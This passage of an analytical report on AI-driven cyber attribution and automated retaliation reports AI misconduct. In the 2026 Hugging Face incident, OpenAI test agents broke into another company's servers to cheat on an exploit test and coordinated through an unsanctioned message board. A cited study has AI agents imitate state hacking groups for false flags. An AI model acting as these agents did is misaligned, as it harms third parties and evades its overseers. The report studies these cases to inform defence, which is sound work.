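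The cautious system still attributed about 90 of the Gorgon Group's 193 files to other groups, often to APT28. A system that usually recognises unfamiliar attackers may therefore fail badly on a particular one, and nobody can test it on an undiscovered group.

In the hardest test, the software could name 12 groups and received 5,615 files from 60 others. It named no group for 94 per cent of those files. The paper reports 92 per cent precision and 95 per cent accuracy for this test, but these averages appear to count correctly naming no group as a success. A government about to retaliate needs to know how often the software is right when it does name a group.

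Judging by the published numbers, the software was right roughly 64 per cent of the time when it named a group. It declined to name one for 94 per cent of 5,615 files and gave the remaining 340 or so a wrong name. The test also contained 904 files from the 12 known groups, and the software named a group for about 630 of them, nearly always correctly. In total, it named a group about 970 times and was right about 620 times.

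The explanation is the same as for the lost drones, where false alarms outnumbered the few real attacks even though the false alarm rate was low. Here unknown attackers supplied six times as many files as known ones. In an easier test, with 25 known groups and 27 per cent of the files from unknown ones, the same calculation gives about 94 per cent. The software declined equally often in both tests. The reliability of its answers depended mostly on how many attackers were new, which a government under attack can only guess.

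### Learning from earlier mistakes

All these tests compare the software's answers with the conclusions of human analysts, because attackers rarely confess. A classifier trained on past attributions learns the analysts' mistakes along with their knowledge, and these tests may not reveal this because the answer key contains the same mistakes.

Suppose that 10 per cent of past attributions are wrong and that a classifier reproduces analysts' conclusions 95 per cent of the time. It will appear to be 95 per cent accurate, but if it copies right and wrong conclusions equally well, it will be right about 86 per cent of the time. Worse, an analyst may treat one of its wrong answers as independent support for the original conclusion and publish a new report, which would add another wrong example to the next set of training data.

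Agreement between sources does not rule this out. Williams and colleagues combined two collections of malware and found 514 files in both, 99 per cent of which had the same attribution in each. This suggests that the people who compiled the collections copied the labels carefully. The agreement would be evidence that the labels were right only if different analysts had reached them independently.

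Even careful copying can be difficult, because the two collections used different names for some groups and the researchers had to translate them first. For the 2014 campaign in DARPA's briefing, someone preparing training data would have had to choose among four names or decide that some of them meant the same group, and the classifier would then have been trained on that choice as if it were fact.

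Public attributions are also incomplete, because governments keep some of their conclusions secret and firms investigate the attacks their customers pay them to investigate. A state whose hackers rarely appear in public reports will rarely appear in the training data, so a program may be more likely to blame a state that appears often.

### AI agents that imitate known groups

Identifying attackers by their habits works only if those habits are hard to copy. Skilled attackers have sometimes planted false clues, as in Olympic Destroyer, the malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics. Balassone and colleagues tested whether AI agents could imitate threat groups without such expertise.

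The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a description of one of five groups, based on the group's page in MITRE's catalogue, and told it to break into a simulated network. Another AI agent had 30 minutes to prepare and then defended the network against an attack lasting about five and a half hours. The researchers used two networks, an office network with about 20 computers and a military exercise network with about 15. They also used two defending models, Opus 4.6 and a smaller one made by Alias Robotics, which employs several of them. They ran each combination of group, network and defender once, for a total of 20 runs.

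The attackers succeeded in all ten runs on the office network. They failed or reached a stalemate in all ten on the military network, where internal barriers stopped them from moving from one computer to another. This also made attribution harder, because an attacker who never gets inside has little chance to display habits.

The agent began every run by scanning the network, looking for services and guessing passwords, whichever group it was imitating. In eight of the ten office runs, it also took over Velociraptor, a tool the defenders used to manage their computers, using passwords that nobody had changed. None of the profiles included this trick. An investigator who saw all eight attacks might reasonably have concluded that one group was behind them.

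Differences appeared only once the agents were well inside. The imitation of APT28 logged in with stolen password hashes, which are scrambled versions of passwords. The imitation of APT29 tricked the central login server into handing over its password data, and the imitation of APT41 recorded passwords as people logged in. The researchers then checked what share of each agent's techniques on the office network also appeared in MITRE's profile of the real group:

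| Group imitated | State that analysts link to it | Computers taken over, by defender (Opus 4.6 / smaller model) | Techniques also in the real group's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT28 | Russia | 6 / 12 | 32 of 45 (71%) |
| APT29 | Russia | 3 / 6 | 33 of 41 (80%) |
| APT41 | China | 4 / 11 | 27 of 42 (64%) |
| APT44 | Russia | 2 / 10 | 25 of 42 (60%) |
| Lazarus Group | North Korea | 8 / 10 | 21 of 38 (55%) |

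Balassone and colleagues conclude that investigators could plausibly mistake these agents for the real groups, and that false-flag operations become "trivially accessible to any actor with model access". The table doesn't establish this, because many techniques are common to several groups. For example, guessing passwords, using valid accounts and logging in with stolen hashes all appear in the profiles of APT28, APT29 and APT41. An agent that was not imitating anyone might have matched all three profiles fairly well. A better test would have included such an agent and compared every attack with all five profiles.

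The agents also left out much of what investigators look for. On the office network they did not write custom malware, encrypt their communications, erase their traces or get in through carefully targeted emails, though several of the real groups are known for these methods. An analyst who examined the files and servers as well as the techniques would probably have become suspicious. The researchers measured how far the techniques overlapped with a list, but did not test whether an analyst or a classifier would name the wrong attacker.

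The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They tested one attacking model and five of the more than 140 groups in the catalogue, and ran each combination only once. An AI model drafted the analysis of the logs, although a human checked it. Nearly all the results came from one piece of software for running the agents. In a preliminary test with different software, the imitations of APT28 and APT29 matched the real profiles about as closely as before.

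In their discussion, the researchers also argue almost the opposite of their claim about imitation. They write that the agents are hard to tell apart because the imitation is "too generic", not because it is too good. If AI agents all behave alike, their habits identify nobody, and software that can return no answer should do so. But if an agent imitates Russia's hackers well, the software will attribute the attack to Russia, perhaps with high confidence. The option to return no answer doesn't help then, because the evidence seems to fit.

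Despite its weaknesses, the experiment is a warning about automatic retaliation. Someone who wants to frame Russia usually has to deceive investigators who may spend months on the case, question informers and ask an AI company who was using its model that day. If software retaliates within minutes, the deception only has to last that long, so an imitation that a good analyst would see through within a week might be enough.

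### What "93 per cent confidence" means

In the imaginary strait, A's software identified state B as the attacker with 93 per cent confidence. Many classifiers produce such figures by dividing 100 per cent among known suspects, leaving no share for an unknown attacker. B may therefore get most of the total even if it fits the evidence badly, as long as every other known suspect fits it worse.

Scores from different classifiers may not be comparable. Williams and colleagues give this as a reason for ranking their classifiers by past performance instead of accepting the highest score. A classifier trained on few examples might give high scores to almost everything and so overrule a better one. Language models can express confidence in words, but this may be no more reliable than these scores. Balassone and colleagues cite earlier research in which such models made inconsistent and overconfident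 attributions.

A confidence figure is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that the software is right in about 93 of every 100 cases in which it reports 93 per cent. Checking this requires many past cases in which the culprit is known. Thousands of malware files exist for this purpose, though the analysts who labelled them may have been wrong. There may be no comparable cases for explosions in a busy strait, so the 93 per cent would come largely from simulations or the designers' assumptions.

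Calibration can also fail when circumstances change. Software that has been right 93 per cent of the time about attackers who weren't trying to deceive it may do much worse against one who has studied how it works. Turning that figure into a probability of guilt also requires an estimate of how likely each state was to attack in the first place.

A's officers would learn more from a description of the evidence than from a single number such as "Russia, 93 per cent". In a cyberattack, for example, the software could report that 33 of the 41 techniques it observed match APT29, that 28 of those also match APT28, that the malware matches neither, and that there is no evidence about who gave the order. Officers who read that would know what to ask next, which they wouldn't know from the number alone.

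## Three attacks whose source was mistaken, disguised or unexpected

A wrong attribution does most harm when someone acts on it before investigators can correct it. In 1998 American officials suspected Iraq of intrusions that teenagers had carried out. In 2018 Russian officers planted evidence against North Korea. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents it was testing had broken into another company's servers. Correcting or completing the first impression took between a week and a month. Nobody retaliated in any of these cases, so any account of what retaliation would have hit is hypothetical.

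### Solar Sunrise, 1998

On 3 February 1998 Air Force monitors noticed an intruder in a computer at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington. Similar intrusions followed at other bases, and investigators named the case Solar Sunrise. The intruders exploited a known flaw in the Solaris operating system, installed programs that recorded passwords, and later returned to collect them. Michael Vatis, who headed the FBI's centre for protecting infrastructure, later told Congress that they had entered more than 500 government and private systems. The military computers among them were unclassified, but the armed forces used such machines for logistics and administration.

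The United States was then sending forces to the Gulf because Iraq was obstructing United Nations weapons inspectors, and some of the intrusions came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. Officials therefore suspected that Iraq was trying to disrupt the deployment. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, warned President Bill Clinton that the intrusions might be the first shots of a cyberwar.

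Investigators traced the connections back from one provider to the next. On 25 February, 22 days after the Air Force noticed the first intrusion, the FBI searched the homes of two teenagers in Cloverdale, California. In March Israeli police arrested Ehud Tenenbaum, an 18-year-old who had been coaching them. None of the three was working for Iraq.

Some later accounts say the US government sent a team to Abu Dhabi to find the computer behind the attack. Vatis's summary for Congress does not mention such a trip, and the story remains unconfirmed. The attack traffic did pass through the United Arab Emirates, but it did not originate there.

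The crisis probably did more than the technical evidence to make Iraq a suspect. Suppose, using invented figures, that Iraq carried out 5 per cent of serious intrusions in an ordinary month, and that a Middle Eastern route was four times as likely if Iraq was responsible as if someone else was. Finding such a route would raise the probability of Iraqi guilt to about 17 per cent. If officials started from 25 per cent because war was near, the same weak clue would raise it to 57 per cent, making Iraq the probable culprit. A higher starting figure is reasonable in a crisis, since states at odds do attack each other. But teenagers were no less active in February 1998 than in other months, and officials who concentrated on Iraq could easily overlook them.

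Software would have had the same difficulty. Deeks and colleagues warn that a state may build its preconceptions about particular countries, possibly faulty, into an algorithm that assesses threats. They also point out that such algorithms learn from correlations but have relatively few recognised armed attacks since 1945 to learn from. In 1998 there were hardly any examples of one state attacking another's computers in the run-up to a war, so the designers would have had to rely mostly on their own suspicions.

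The target of an automatic counterattack would have depended on the software's rule. If it had hit back at the visible source, it would have damaged an internet provider in the Emirates, a country friendly to the United States, and cut off uninvolved customers. If it had used the route and the political situation to pick the state most likely to be responsible, it would have struck Iraq. Iraq had not carried out the intrusions, and an American attack on it could have ended the negotiations over inspections. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, reached an agreement with Iraq on 23 February, two days before the FBI searched the houses in Cloverdale.

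### Olympic Destroyer, 2018

Unlike the teenagers, the people who attacked the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, tried to frame someone else, using false evidence they had prepared in advance. On 9 February 2018, as the opening ceremony began, malware disabled the organisers' Wi-Fi, official website and ticket-printing system. Technicians restored most services by the next morning. On 12 February, researchers at Cisco Talos, the security arm of the network company Cisco, published an analysis of the malware, which they called Olympic Destroyer.

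Its code resembled the work of several groups. Some of its techniques were similar to those of NotPetya, the malware Russia had used against Ukraine the year before, and other researchers found fragments they associated with Chinese groups. The most specific clues pointed to the Lazarus Group, which analysts link to North Korea. One file name was close to one Lazarus had used in the 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank, and the part of the program that destroyed files also resembled the group's earlier code.

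The strongest clue was the Rich header, a hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools write into a program when they build it. The header lists the versions of the tools and how often each was used, so two programs with the same header probably came from the same developers. The Russian security firm Kaspersky compared the header with those in its collection and found an exact match with a Lazarus program and with no other file, malicious or harmless.

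An automated system could have made that comparison in seconds, and the match would have seemed to justify high confidence. Kaspersky's researchers had doubts because they had also investigated a victim's network in South Korea, where the intruders had not behaved like Lazarus. They went back and checked the header against the rest of the program. The header listed tools from the late 1990s, but the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when Microsoft released those tools. Someone had evidently copied the header from a Lazarus program into this one.

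Kaspersky announced this on 8 March, 27 days after the attack. The finding meant that the header was no longer evidence against North Korea, but it didn't identify the attacker, because anyone with a copy of the Lazarus program could have forged it. Other evidence pointed to Russia. Michael Matonis, an analyst at the security firm FireEye, started from an infected document that the attackers had emailed to their targets and found related documents and servers. These eventually led him to an internet domain that hackers had used against American state election systems in 2016. Attackers can fake this kind of evidence too, but it is more work, because they would have to control another group's servers or plan the connection years ahead.

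The Washington Post reported on 24 February, 15 days after the attack, that American intelligence officials blamed Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, and believed it had tried to make North Korea look guilty. Formal accusations came only in October 2020, when the United States charged six GRU officers with this and other attacks. Britain said on the same day that the GRU had posed as North Korean and Chinese hackers.

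No government publicly blamed North Korea in the meantime, and many people suspected Russia from the start. The International Olympic Committee had barred Russia from competing under its own flag because of doping, which gave Moscow a motive. North Korea had sent athletes to the Games, and Kim Jong Un's sister was in the stadium for the opening ceremony. The political context, which had misled officials in 1998, was a better guide than the technical evidence in 2018. A government therefore can't solve the problem by programming its software to always favor one kind of evidence.

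A system that retaliated on the basis of the Rich header would have attacked North Korea while its delegation was in South Korea to compete and hold talks. Retaliation would not have protected the Games, because the malware was already running inside the organisers' network and destroying files without outside help. The Games were protected by disconnecting infected computers and restoring the data.

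Software can now check whether a Rich header fits the program that contains it. But investigators learned to make this check because of Olympic Destroyer, and the next forger will presumably fake a clue that the software does not yet check.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

Unlike the two older cases, the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, did not end with the names of people who had decided to attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that an intruder had got into part of the company's systems and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had detected the intrusion earlier that week, partly with AI software that sorts security alerts.

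The first evidence was a log of more than 17,000 actions, spread over many temporary computing environments and controlled through public internet services. Hugging Face concluded that a system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack. Its own agents analysed the log in hours instead of the usual days. They produced a timeline, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys, but they did not identify the attacker. The company did not even know whether the attacker was using a commercial AI model with its safeguards removed or a model that anyone could download. It reported the case to law enforcement and did not publicly accuse anyone.

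Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote on X that "we suspected last week's cyberattack might have come from a frontier lab", meaning one of the companies that develop the most capable AI. He cited the sophistication of the agent. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Its AI Models Were Behind Autonomous Cyberattack On Hugging Face* (2026) places this remark before OpenAI's admission, but Delangue adds in the same post that the suspicion "turns out" to be right, so he wrote it afterwards. People tend to remember their correct guesses better than their wrong ones, but this private suspicion was narrower than anything in the public disclosure.

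It was also a guess about the kind of organisation responsible, since a spy agency with an equally good model could have produced much the same log. In 1998 Hamre called the intrusions the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had yet seen, but the culprits were teenagers using a known flaw. Sophistication alone is therefore poor evidence of who carried out an attack, and it gets poorer as more people get access to capable models.

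### Four days from disclosure to culprit

The day after the disclosure, OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, contacted the company to ask whether its own data was affected, according to OpenAI's August technical report. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring software flagged unusual activity in its research systems. Staff connected the activity to ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit software flaws, but not yet to Hugging Face.

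The two companies made the connection on 20 July by comparing evidence. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because it knew that its attacker had taken them. In its own investigation, it had also found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers.

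The server name had apparently given Hugging Face a clue to OpenAI, but Hugging Face was not sure what it meant. An OpenAI server could have been the origin of the attack, another victim or a hijacked relay, and only OpenAI had the records to determine which. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face had disclosed the attack five days earlier without knowing who was behind it.

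OpenAI's report dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11 to 13 July, so the companies found the culprit nine days after the compromise began and a week after it ended. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the start of the wider attack to 9 July. Either way, the companies found the culprit faster than investigators did in the two older cases. The owner of the agents cooperated, which a hostile government would not have done.

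Luck also helped. Agents attacking OpenAI's own systems set off the 19 July alert, and OpenAI says this activity played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems that weekend, the company might have taken much longer to start looking.

Governments in a crisis can sometimes avoid a war by asking the suspected attacker whether it was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI would have sincerely but wrongly denied responsibility. Hugging Face would have learned much more from exchanging server names and credentials with OpenAI than from a simple denial. Two rival states would find such an exchange much harder, since each would have to reveal what it knew about the other's networks.

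### An attack that nobody ordered

OpenAI had told the models to pursue advanced attacks inside a closed test environment and had removed some of their safeguards to measure what they could do. The models inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test and broke in to get them. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, which describes the entire intrusion as an attempt to cheat on the test.

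*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The investigators found that the agents had coordinated a hack lasting several days through a shared message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. The coordination had arisen among the agents, although an analyst would normally take it as a sign of a human team with a leader.

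Experts disagreed about how to describe responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to the idea that an AI had gone rogue. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards", he said, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026). Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University called the attack almost entirely self-directed and was struck that the agents had apparently chosen their target independently.

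Both are right about different decisions. People at OpenAI chose the test and the instructions and decided which safeguards to leave out, but nobody there chose the target. Staff also missed a chance to stop the agents on 27 June, before the break-in, when a monitoring alert led them to agents using an internal service as a message board during the same kind of test. The staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI's report acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The company was therefore at fault for carelessness, but it did not intend an attack.

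Attribution of the Hugging Face attack ends at the organisation, because there was no human operator and no state gave the order. Attribution software that must choose among known threat groups cannot record this. Even a result of "unknown" would suggest that a hidden person or government remained to be found.

Logs may still contain evidence of an attacker's intentions. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told readers of the company's report that whenever the agent issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it used an option that only simulates the effect. Forlini reports that most of the agent's roughly 17,600 actions failed. An analyst with time to study the log could conclude that the intruder was exploring, not trying to cause damage. But a spy preparing a later attack might behave the same way, so the log alone could not have ruled out a hostile state.

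### What a counterattack would have hit in July

The agents attacked Hugging Face through an application they had taken over. It belonged to a customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing power, and the customer had left it open to the internet. Modal's own platform was not compromised. If Hugging Face had run software that struck back at the visible source, it would first have hit this customer, damaging the application and perhaps other work on the same machine, while the agents carried on from somewhere else. They had used accounts on four outside services, and Hugging Face described control of the attack as moving by itself between public services.

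The application belonged to a cybersecurity test called CyberGym. An investigator who looked no further might well have suspected the people who ran CyberGym, since the attack also appeared to use software made for security research. Hugging Face later said explicitly that ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in running OpenAI's test.

Software that traced the traffic one step further would have correctly identified OpenAI. If the victim had been another country's defence ministry and its software had then disabled OpenAI's servers, the US government would have seen a foreign military attack one of America's most important companies. Because it had neither ordered nor known about the original attack, it would have had good reason to believe that the foreign state had struck first. Identifying OpenAI would not have helped unless the ministry also knew that neither the company nor the US government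 had intended the attack.

Hugging Face and OpenAI needed none of this to stop the agents. Hugging Face closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, and OpenAI shut down the tests. Hugging Face also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day, which is useful because the attack took place over a weekend. Automation helped the company detect and understand the attack, but people decided what to do.

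### Provoking a counterattack on a third state

In all three incidents, the attackers would have preferred that nobody struck back. In the deception that Deeks and colleagues describe, the attacker takes over a third state's computers and wants the victim's software to counterattack that state. If the third state strikes back, it is at war with the victim, and the attacker is on neither side.

An attacker might, for example, launch an operation from a water company's control system. If the victim's software disables that system, a city loses its water. Deeks and colleagues expect a self-defence algorithm to receive forged recordings and other false evidence from attackers, so each forgery could raise the software's estimate of the threat. They argue that machine learning makes such deception more likely to be attempted and to succeed.

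This is plausible, but the scenario needs several things to go right for the attacker:

| What the provocation needs | Solar Sunrise | Olympic Destroyer | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that leads to an innocent party | Yes, an Emirati internet provider | Yes, forged North Korean traces | Yes, a Modal customer's application |
| An attacker who wants that party to take the blame | No | Yes | No |
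| A victim that believes the evidence | Partly; officials suspected Iraq | No government did so publicly | No |
| Software that answers with a damaging counterattack | No | No | No |
| A third state that learns who struck it and strikes back | No | No | No |
| A truth that emerges too late | About three weeks to the culprits | About two weeks to press reports | About a week after the attack ended |

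The incidents support the first condition well. Attackers routinely work through other people's computers, and even agents with no wish to frame anyone did so. Olympic Destroyer also shows that a state will forge evidence against another state and tailor it to the tools analysts use. The GRU may only have wanted to confuse investigators, not to provoke a war between the two Koreas. The mixture of Russian, Chinese and North Korean traces fits an attempt to confuse better than an attempt to provoke.

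Solar Sunrise complicates the scenario, because the provocation works best if the state being framed is already a plausible enemy. The traffic came through the Emirates, but officials suspected Iraq. To frame Iraq, someone would only have needed to attack the right targets from somewhere in the region at the right time, without taking over any Iraqi computers. But they would probably have failed to provoke an American attack on the Emirates, because no one in Washington thought the Emirates had a motive for the intrusions.

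No incident supports the conditions in the middle of the table. Deeks and colleagues wrote in 2018 that, to their knowledge, most cyber defences only protected their own networks, for instance by putting up firewalls or disconnecting. The nearest public example of the automated counterattack the scenario requires is MonsterMind, as Snowden described it, but nobody has confirmed that the NSA built it. The attacker would also have to know that such a system exists and roughly what triggers it. A state may keep both secret, although an attacker could learn something from small trial attacks.

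The third state's reaction may be the biggest obstacle. Its engineers first have to discover that the damage to the water system was deliberate and came from the victim. Its government then has to decide to use force. Because it knows that it did not attack anyone, it has an obvious reason to telephone the victim and ask what happened. But if the third state has also automated its self-defence, this obstacle disappears. Deeks and colleagues warn that two states with such algorithms could find themselves in an armed conflict without either immediately knowing it.

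Suppose that the attacker has a 70 per cent chance of deceiving the victim's software and that the counterattack then has a 50 per cent chance of doing serious damage. If the third state's leaders decide whether to strike back, and do so without checking 20 per cent of the time, the provocation succeeds in 7 per cent of attempts. If software decides and strikes back 90 per cent of the time, the provocation succeeds in about 32 per cent. These probabilities are guesses, but the comparison shows why a state has an interest in its neighbours' policies on automated retaliation as well as its own.

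Either state can spoil the provocateur's plan by waiting. Kaspersky took 27 days to expose the forged header, and by then an automatic exchange of attacks would have been over for almost as long. If a state could block the attack but delay its counterattack for a month, the provocateur would need a deception that could survive a month of investigation. The provocateur would also risk both states discovering what it had done and turning against it together.

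A rule against damaging infrastructure would also help, because the attacker wants the counterattack to cut off a city's water. But once attackers learn that the victim's software never strikes a water company or a hospital, they have a reason to launch every attack from a computer inside one. The victim could then only block the attack or ask the third state to shut the computer down.

The Hugging Face case suggests that a similar chain of events could start without a provocateur. Agents looking for test answers chose a Modal customer's application as their base because it was open and useful to them. They might as easily have found an open computer at a power company in another country, and their target might have been a military network. Software that retaliates within minutes could treat the result much like the provocation that Deeks and colleagues describe. Investigators would later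 trace the attack to a company that had left a test running over the weekend, rather than to an enemy government.

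## Does a promise to retaliate automatically deter? A model with uncertain blame

A government might accept some risk of striking the wrong party if it expects automatic retaliation to prevent attacks. An enemy may hope that frightened or divided leaders will not hit back, but an automatic response would not depend on their decision. The argument goes back to Cold War writing on nuclear weapons, which mostly assumed that the attacker's identity would be known.

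The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a threat is more convincing when whoever makes it can no longer back down. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he quoted his own earlier book, which said that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has to expect a fight. Nikita Khrushchev tried something similar in 1959, when he warned that "our rockets will fly automatically" if the other side sent in tanks, according to Athenarium, which takes the quotation from Schelling. He was probably bluffing, since Soviet engineers began work on Perimeter only 15 years later.

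In 1960, the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn imagined an extreme case of automatic retaliation, the Doomsday Machine. A computer would set off a device that killed everyone on earth if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. Retaliation would be terrifying and almost certain, but Kahn rejected the machine because nobody could control it and one malfunction would kill too many people. The machine would not need to identify the attacker, but a state that wants to punish only its attacker would, and this changes how well the threat works.

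### The players and what they want

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models deterrence as a game with one defender and several possible attackers. Chance may give one attacker an opportunity to strike, who then decides whether to take it. The defender then receives a signal, which represents all its evidence, such as the servers involved, the style of the code and the choice of target. The signal can be a false alarm, miss a real attack or point to the wrong attacker. The defender decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

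An attacker gains *x* by attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender loses *K* when attacked and gains *y* by retaliating against the guilty party. This gain may represent the benefit of stopping an ongoing attack, building a reputation or taking revenge. Retaliating against an innocent party gives the defender *y* − 1, which is a loss because *y* is less than 1. *K* is larger than *y*, so the defender would rather have peace than be attacked and retaliate against the guilty party.

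Given these payoffs, the defender retaliates against a suspect if the probability that the suspect is guilty exceeds 1 − *y*. If *y* is 0.4, for example, the defender needs to be more than 60 per cent sure. An attacker attacks if *x* is greater than the amount by which attacking raises its risk of retaliation.

Under the attacker's rule, retaliating by mistake weakens deterrence. Suppose a state faces an 80 per cent risk of retaliation if it attacks and a 30 per cent risk if it does nothing. Attacking adds 50 percentage points to its risk, so it will attack if *x* is above 0.5. If the defender never retaliated by mistake, the same state would attack only if *x* was above 0.8.

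### Hiding behind a likelier suspect

Most alerts can be false even if the software is accurate, as with the fleet's lost drones. If 1 event in 1,000 is an attack, and the software detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm for 1 per cent of other events, then 100,000 events will produce 99 correct alerts and 999 false ones, so about 9 per cent of alerts will be correct.

Now suppose an attack did take place and there are two suspects, A and B. (A was the victim in the strait example, but is a suspect here.) A carries out 70 per cent of attacks and B 30 per cent, and the software identifies the right attacker 85 per cent of the time. In 1,000 attacks, it correctly attributes 595 to A and wrongly attributes 45 of B's to A, so a verdict against A is 93 per cent reliable. It correctly attributes 255 to B and wrongly attributes 105 of A's to B, so a verdict against B is only 71 per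 cent reliable.

The 93 per cent applies only if a real attack triggered the alert. If false alarms name A as often as genuine alerts do, an alert that names A has about an 8 per cent chance of being right about both the attack and the culprit. An officer who saw only "A, 93 per cent" on a screen could badly overestimate the chance that A had attacked, even though the figure was calculated correctly.

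If A becomes more aggressive and its share of attacks rises to 90 per cent, then out of 1,000 attacks the software will correctly blame B for 85 and wrongly blame B for 135 that A carried out. A verdict against B will be right only 39 per cent of the time, although the software works as well as before. A defender who needs to be 60 per cent sure would have retaliated against B before A's share rose, but now won't. B can attack without fear of punishment, because the defender will assume that A probably did it.

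Baliga and colleagues prove this in general. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, all the others attack at least as often as before, and usually more. The increase has a limit, because as B attacks more, a verdict against B becomes more believable. In this example, the defender would start retaliating again once B was behind about 21 per cent of attacks. The model therefore has only one equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. If all attackers attack twice as often, each remains as suspect as before. Crime waves can be different, because when all criminals commit more crimes, the police run short of officers and each criminal is less likely to be arrested.

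This makes it risky to concentrate on the worst offenders, as the Pentagon's 2018 cyber strategy did by focusing on Russia and China. Alexander Wolitzky says in MIT News' *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy* that a first instinct to retaliate against those two after every attack "gives North Korea and Iran impunity". The paper supports this with theory and a few incidents, but offers no data on whether states attack more when another state is under suspicion. Russia imitated North Korea in its attack on the 2018 Olympics, using that country's reputation as cover, but it might have attacked even if North Korea had been better behaved.

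### Whom a false flag imitates

In an extension of the model, one attacker can disguise its attacks as someone else's. Other things being equal, it prefers to imitate a state that attacks often, is easy to detect and identify, and uses methods the attacker can copy well.

An attacker can deflect blame by imitating a state that the defender recognises easily. If that state's own attacks nearly always leave recognisable traces, those traces strongly suggest that it is guilty, and less suspicion falls on the imitator. So software that becomes better at recognising one group's habits also makes that group a better disguise, at least until the software can distinguish the copy from the original. AI agents that can read a public profile of a group and copy some of its techniques presumably make such imitation easier.

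Baliga and colleagues use the model to explain why the United States has been reluctant to retaliate for attacks that seem to come from China. In 2009, investigators traced GhostNet, a spying operation against governments and companies around the world, to China, but noted that another state might have been operating from there. In Titan Rain, an earlier series of intrusions, hackers obtained Army helicopter specifications and the Air Force's flight-planning software, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018). American experts suspected the Chinese government but couldn't rule out rogue civilians or another country. Fear of blaming the wrong party is a plausible reason for restraint, but the United States also spies on China and may not have wanted to make spying a reason for retaliation.

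### When better attribution weakens deterrence

With the attackers' behaviour held fixed, better information can only help the defender. But attackers change their behaviour when they learn what the defender can detect, so some improvements lead to more attacks:

| Change in the defender's information | Effect on deterrence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | Stronger | Each alert is better evidence, and attacking adds more to the attacker's risk |
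| More attacks detected, and the culprit is clear | Stronger | The culprit faces more retaliation, and evidence against others stays as good |
| More attacks detected, and identification is as good as before | Stronger | Real attacks make up a larger share of alerts |
| Attacks too ambiguous to punish go unnoticed instead | Stronger | They no longer confuse the evidence against other attackers |
| More attacks detected, but the culprit is unclear | Possibly weaker | The new cases make the defender doubt its other verdicts |
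| Conclusive evidence found in some cases that already led to retaliation | Possibly weaker | The remaining evidence becomes less convincing |

Baliga and colleagues use an invented example to illustrate the danger of detecting attacks without identifying the culprit. In it, Israel and Saudi Arabia may attack Iran. Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, and the rest look Israeli. A Saudi attack is equally likely to go unnoticed, look Israeli or look Saudi. Israel takes 80 per cent of its opportunities to attack, and Saudi Arabia takes 50 per cent. Iran retaliates if it is more than 75 per cent sure of the culprit. An attack that looks Israeli is Israeli 76 per cent of the time, and one that looks Saudi is always Saudi, so Iran retaliates in both cases.

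Iran then improves its sensors and detects every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. At the old rates of attack, one that looks Saudi is now Saudi only 38 per cent of the time, so Iran stops retaliating for attacks that look Saudi. Saudi Arabia is no longer deterred and attacks at every opportunity. Since some of its attacks look Israeli, the probability that an Israeli-looking attack is Israeli falls to 62 per cent, and Iran stops retaliating against Israel too. Israel and Saudi Arabia end up attacking whenever they can, and Iran never retaliates.

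Conclusive evidence can also backfire. In another example, the United States receives an alert pointing to North Korean servers in 75 per cent of attacks and in 25 per cent of cases with no attack. It sometimes retaliates, and North Korea attacks at a quarter of its opportunities. American analysts then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and can find it in 25 per cent of attacks. An alert without the code is now weaker evidence, because a real attack might have contained the code. At the old rate of attack, the probability that such an alert is real falls from 50 to 40 per cent, which is too low for the United States to retaliate.

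If the United States retaliates only when the code appears, attacking raises North Korea's risk of retaliation by 25 percentage points, but deterring it takes an increase of 33. North Korea therefore attacks more often, at a third of its opportunities. At that rate, an alert without the code is just convincing enough for the United States to retaliate some of the time. Sandeep Baliga told Kellogg Insight that better identification could make a defender "retaliate less on average".

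One entry in the table leaves out a practical benefit of detection. In the model, detection matters mainly because it may lead to retaliation, so an attack that nobody can attribute is better left unnoticed. But a real defender who notices an intrusion can still close the hole and replace stolen passwords, which is a good reason to detect ambiguous attacks even if they make retaliation harder.

### A promise made in advance

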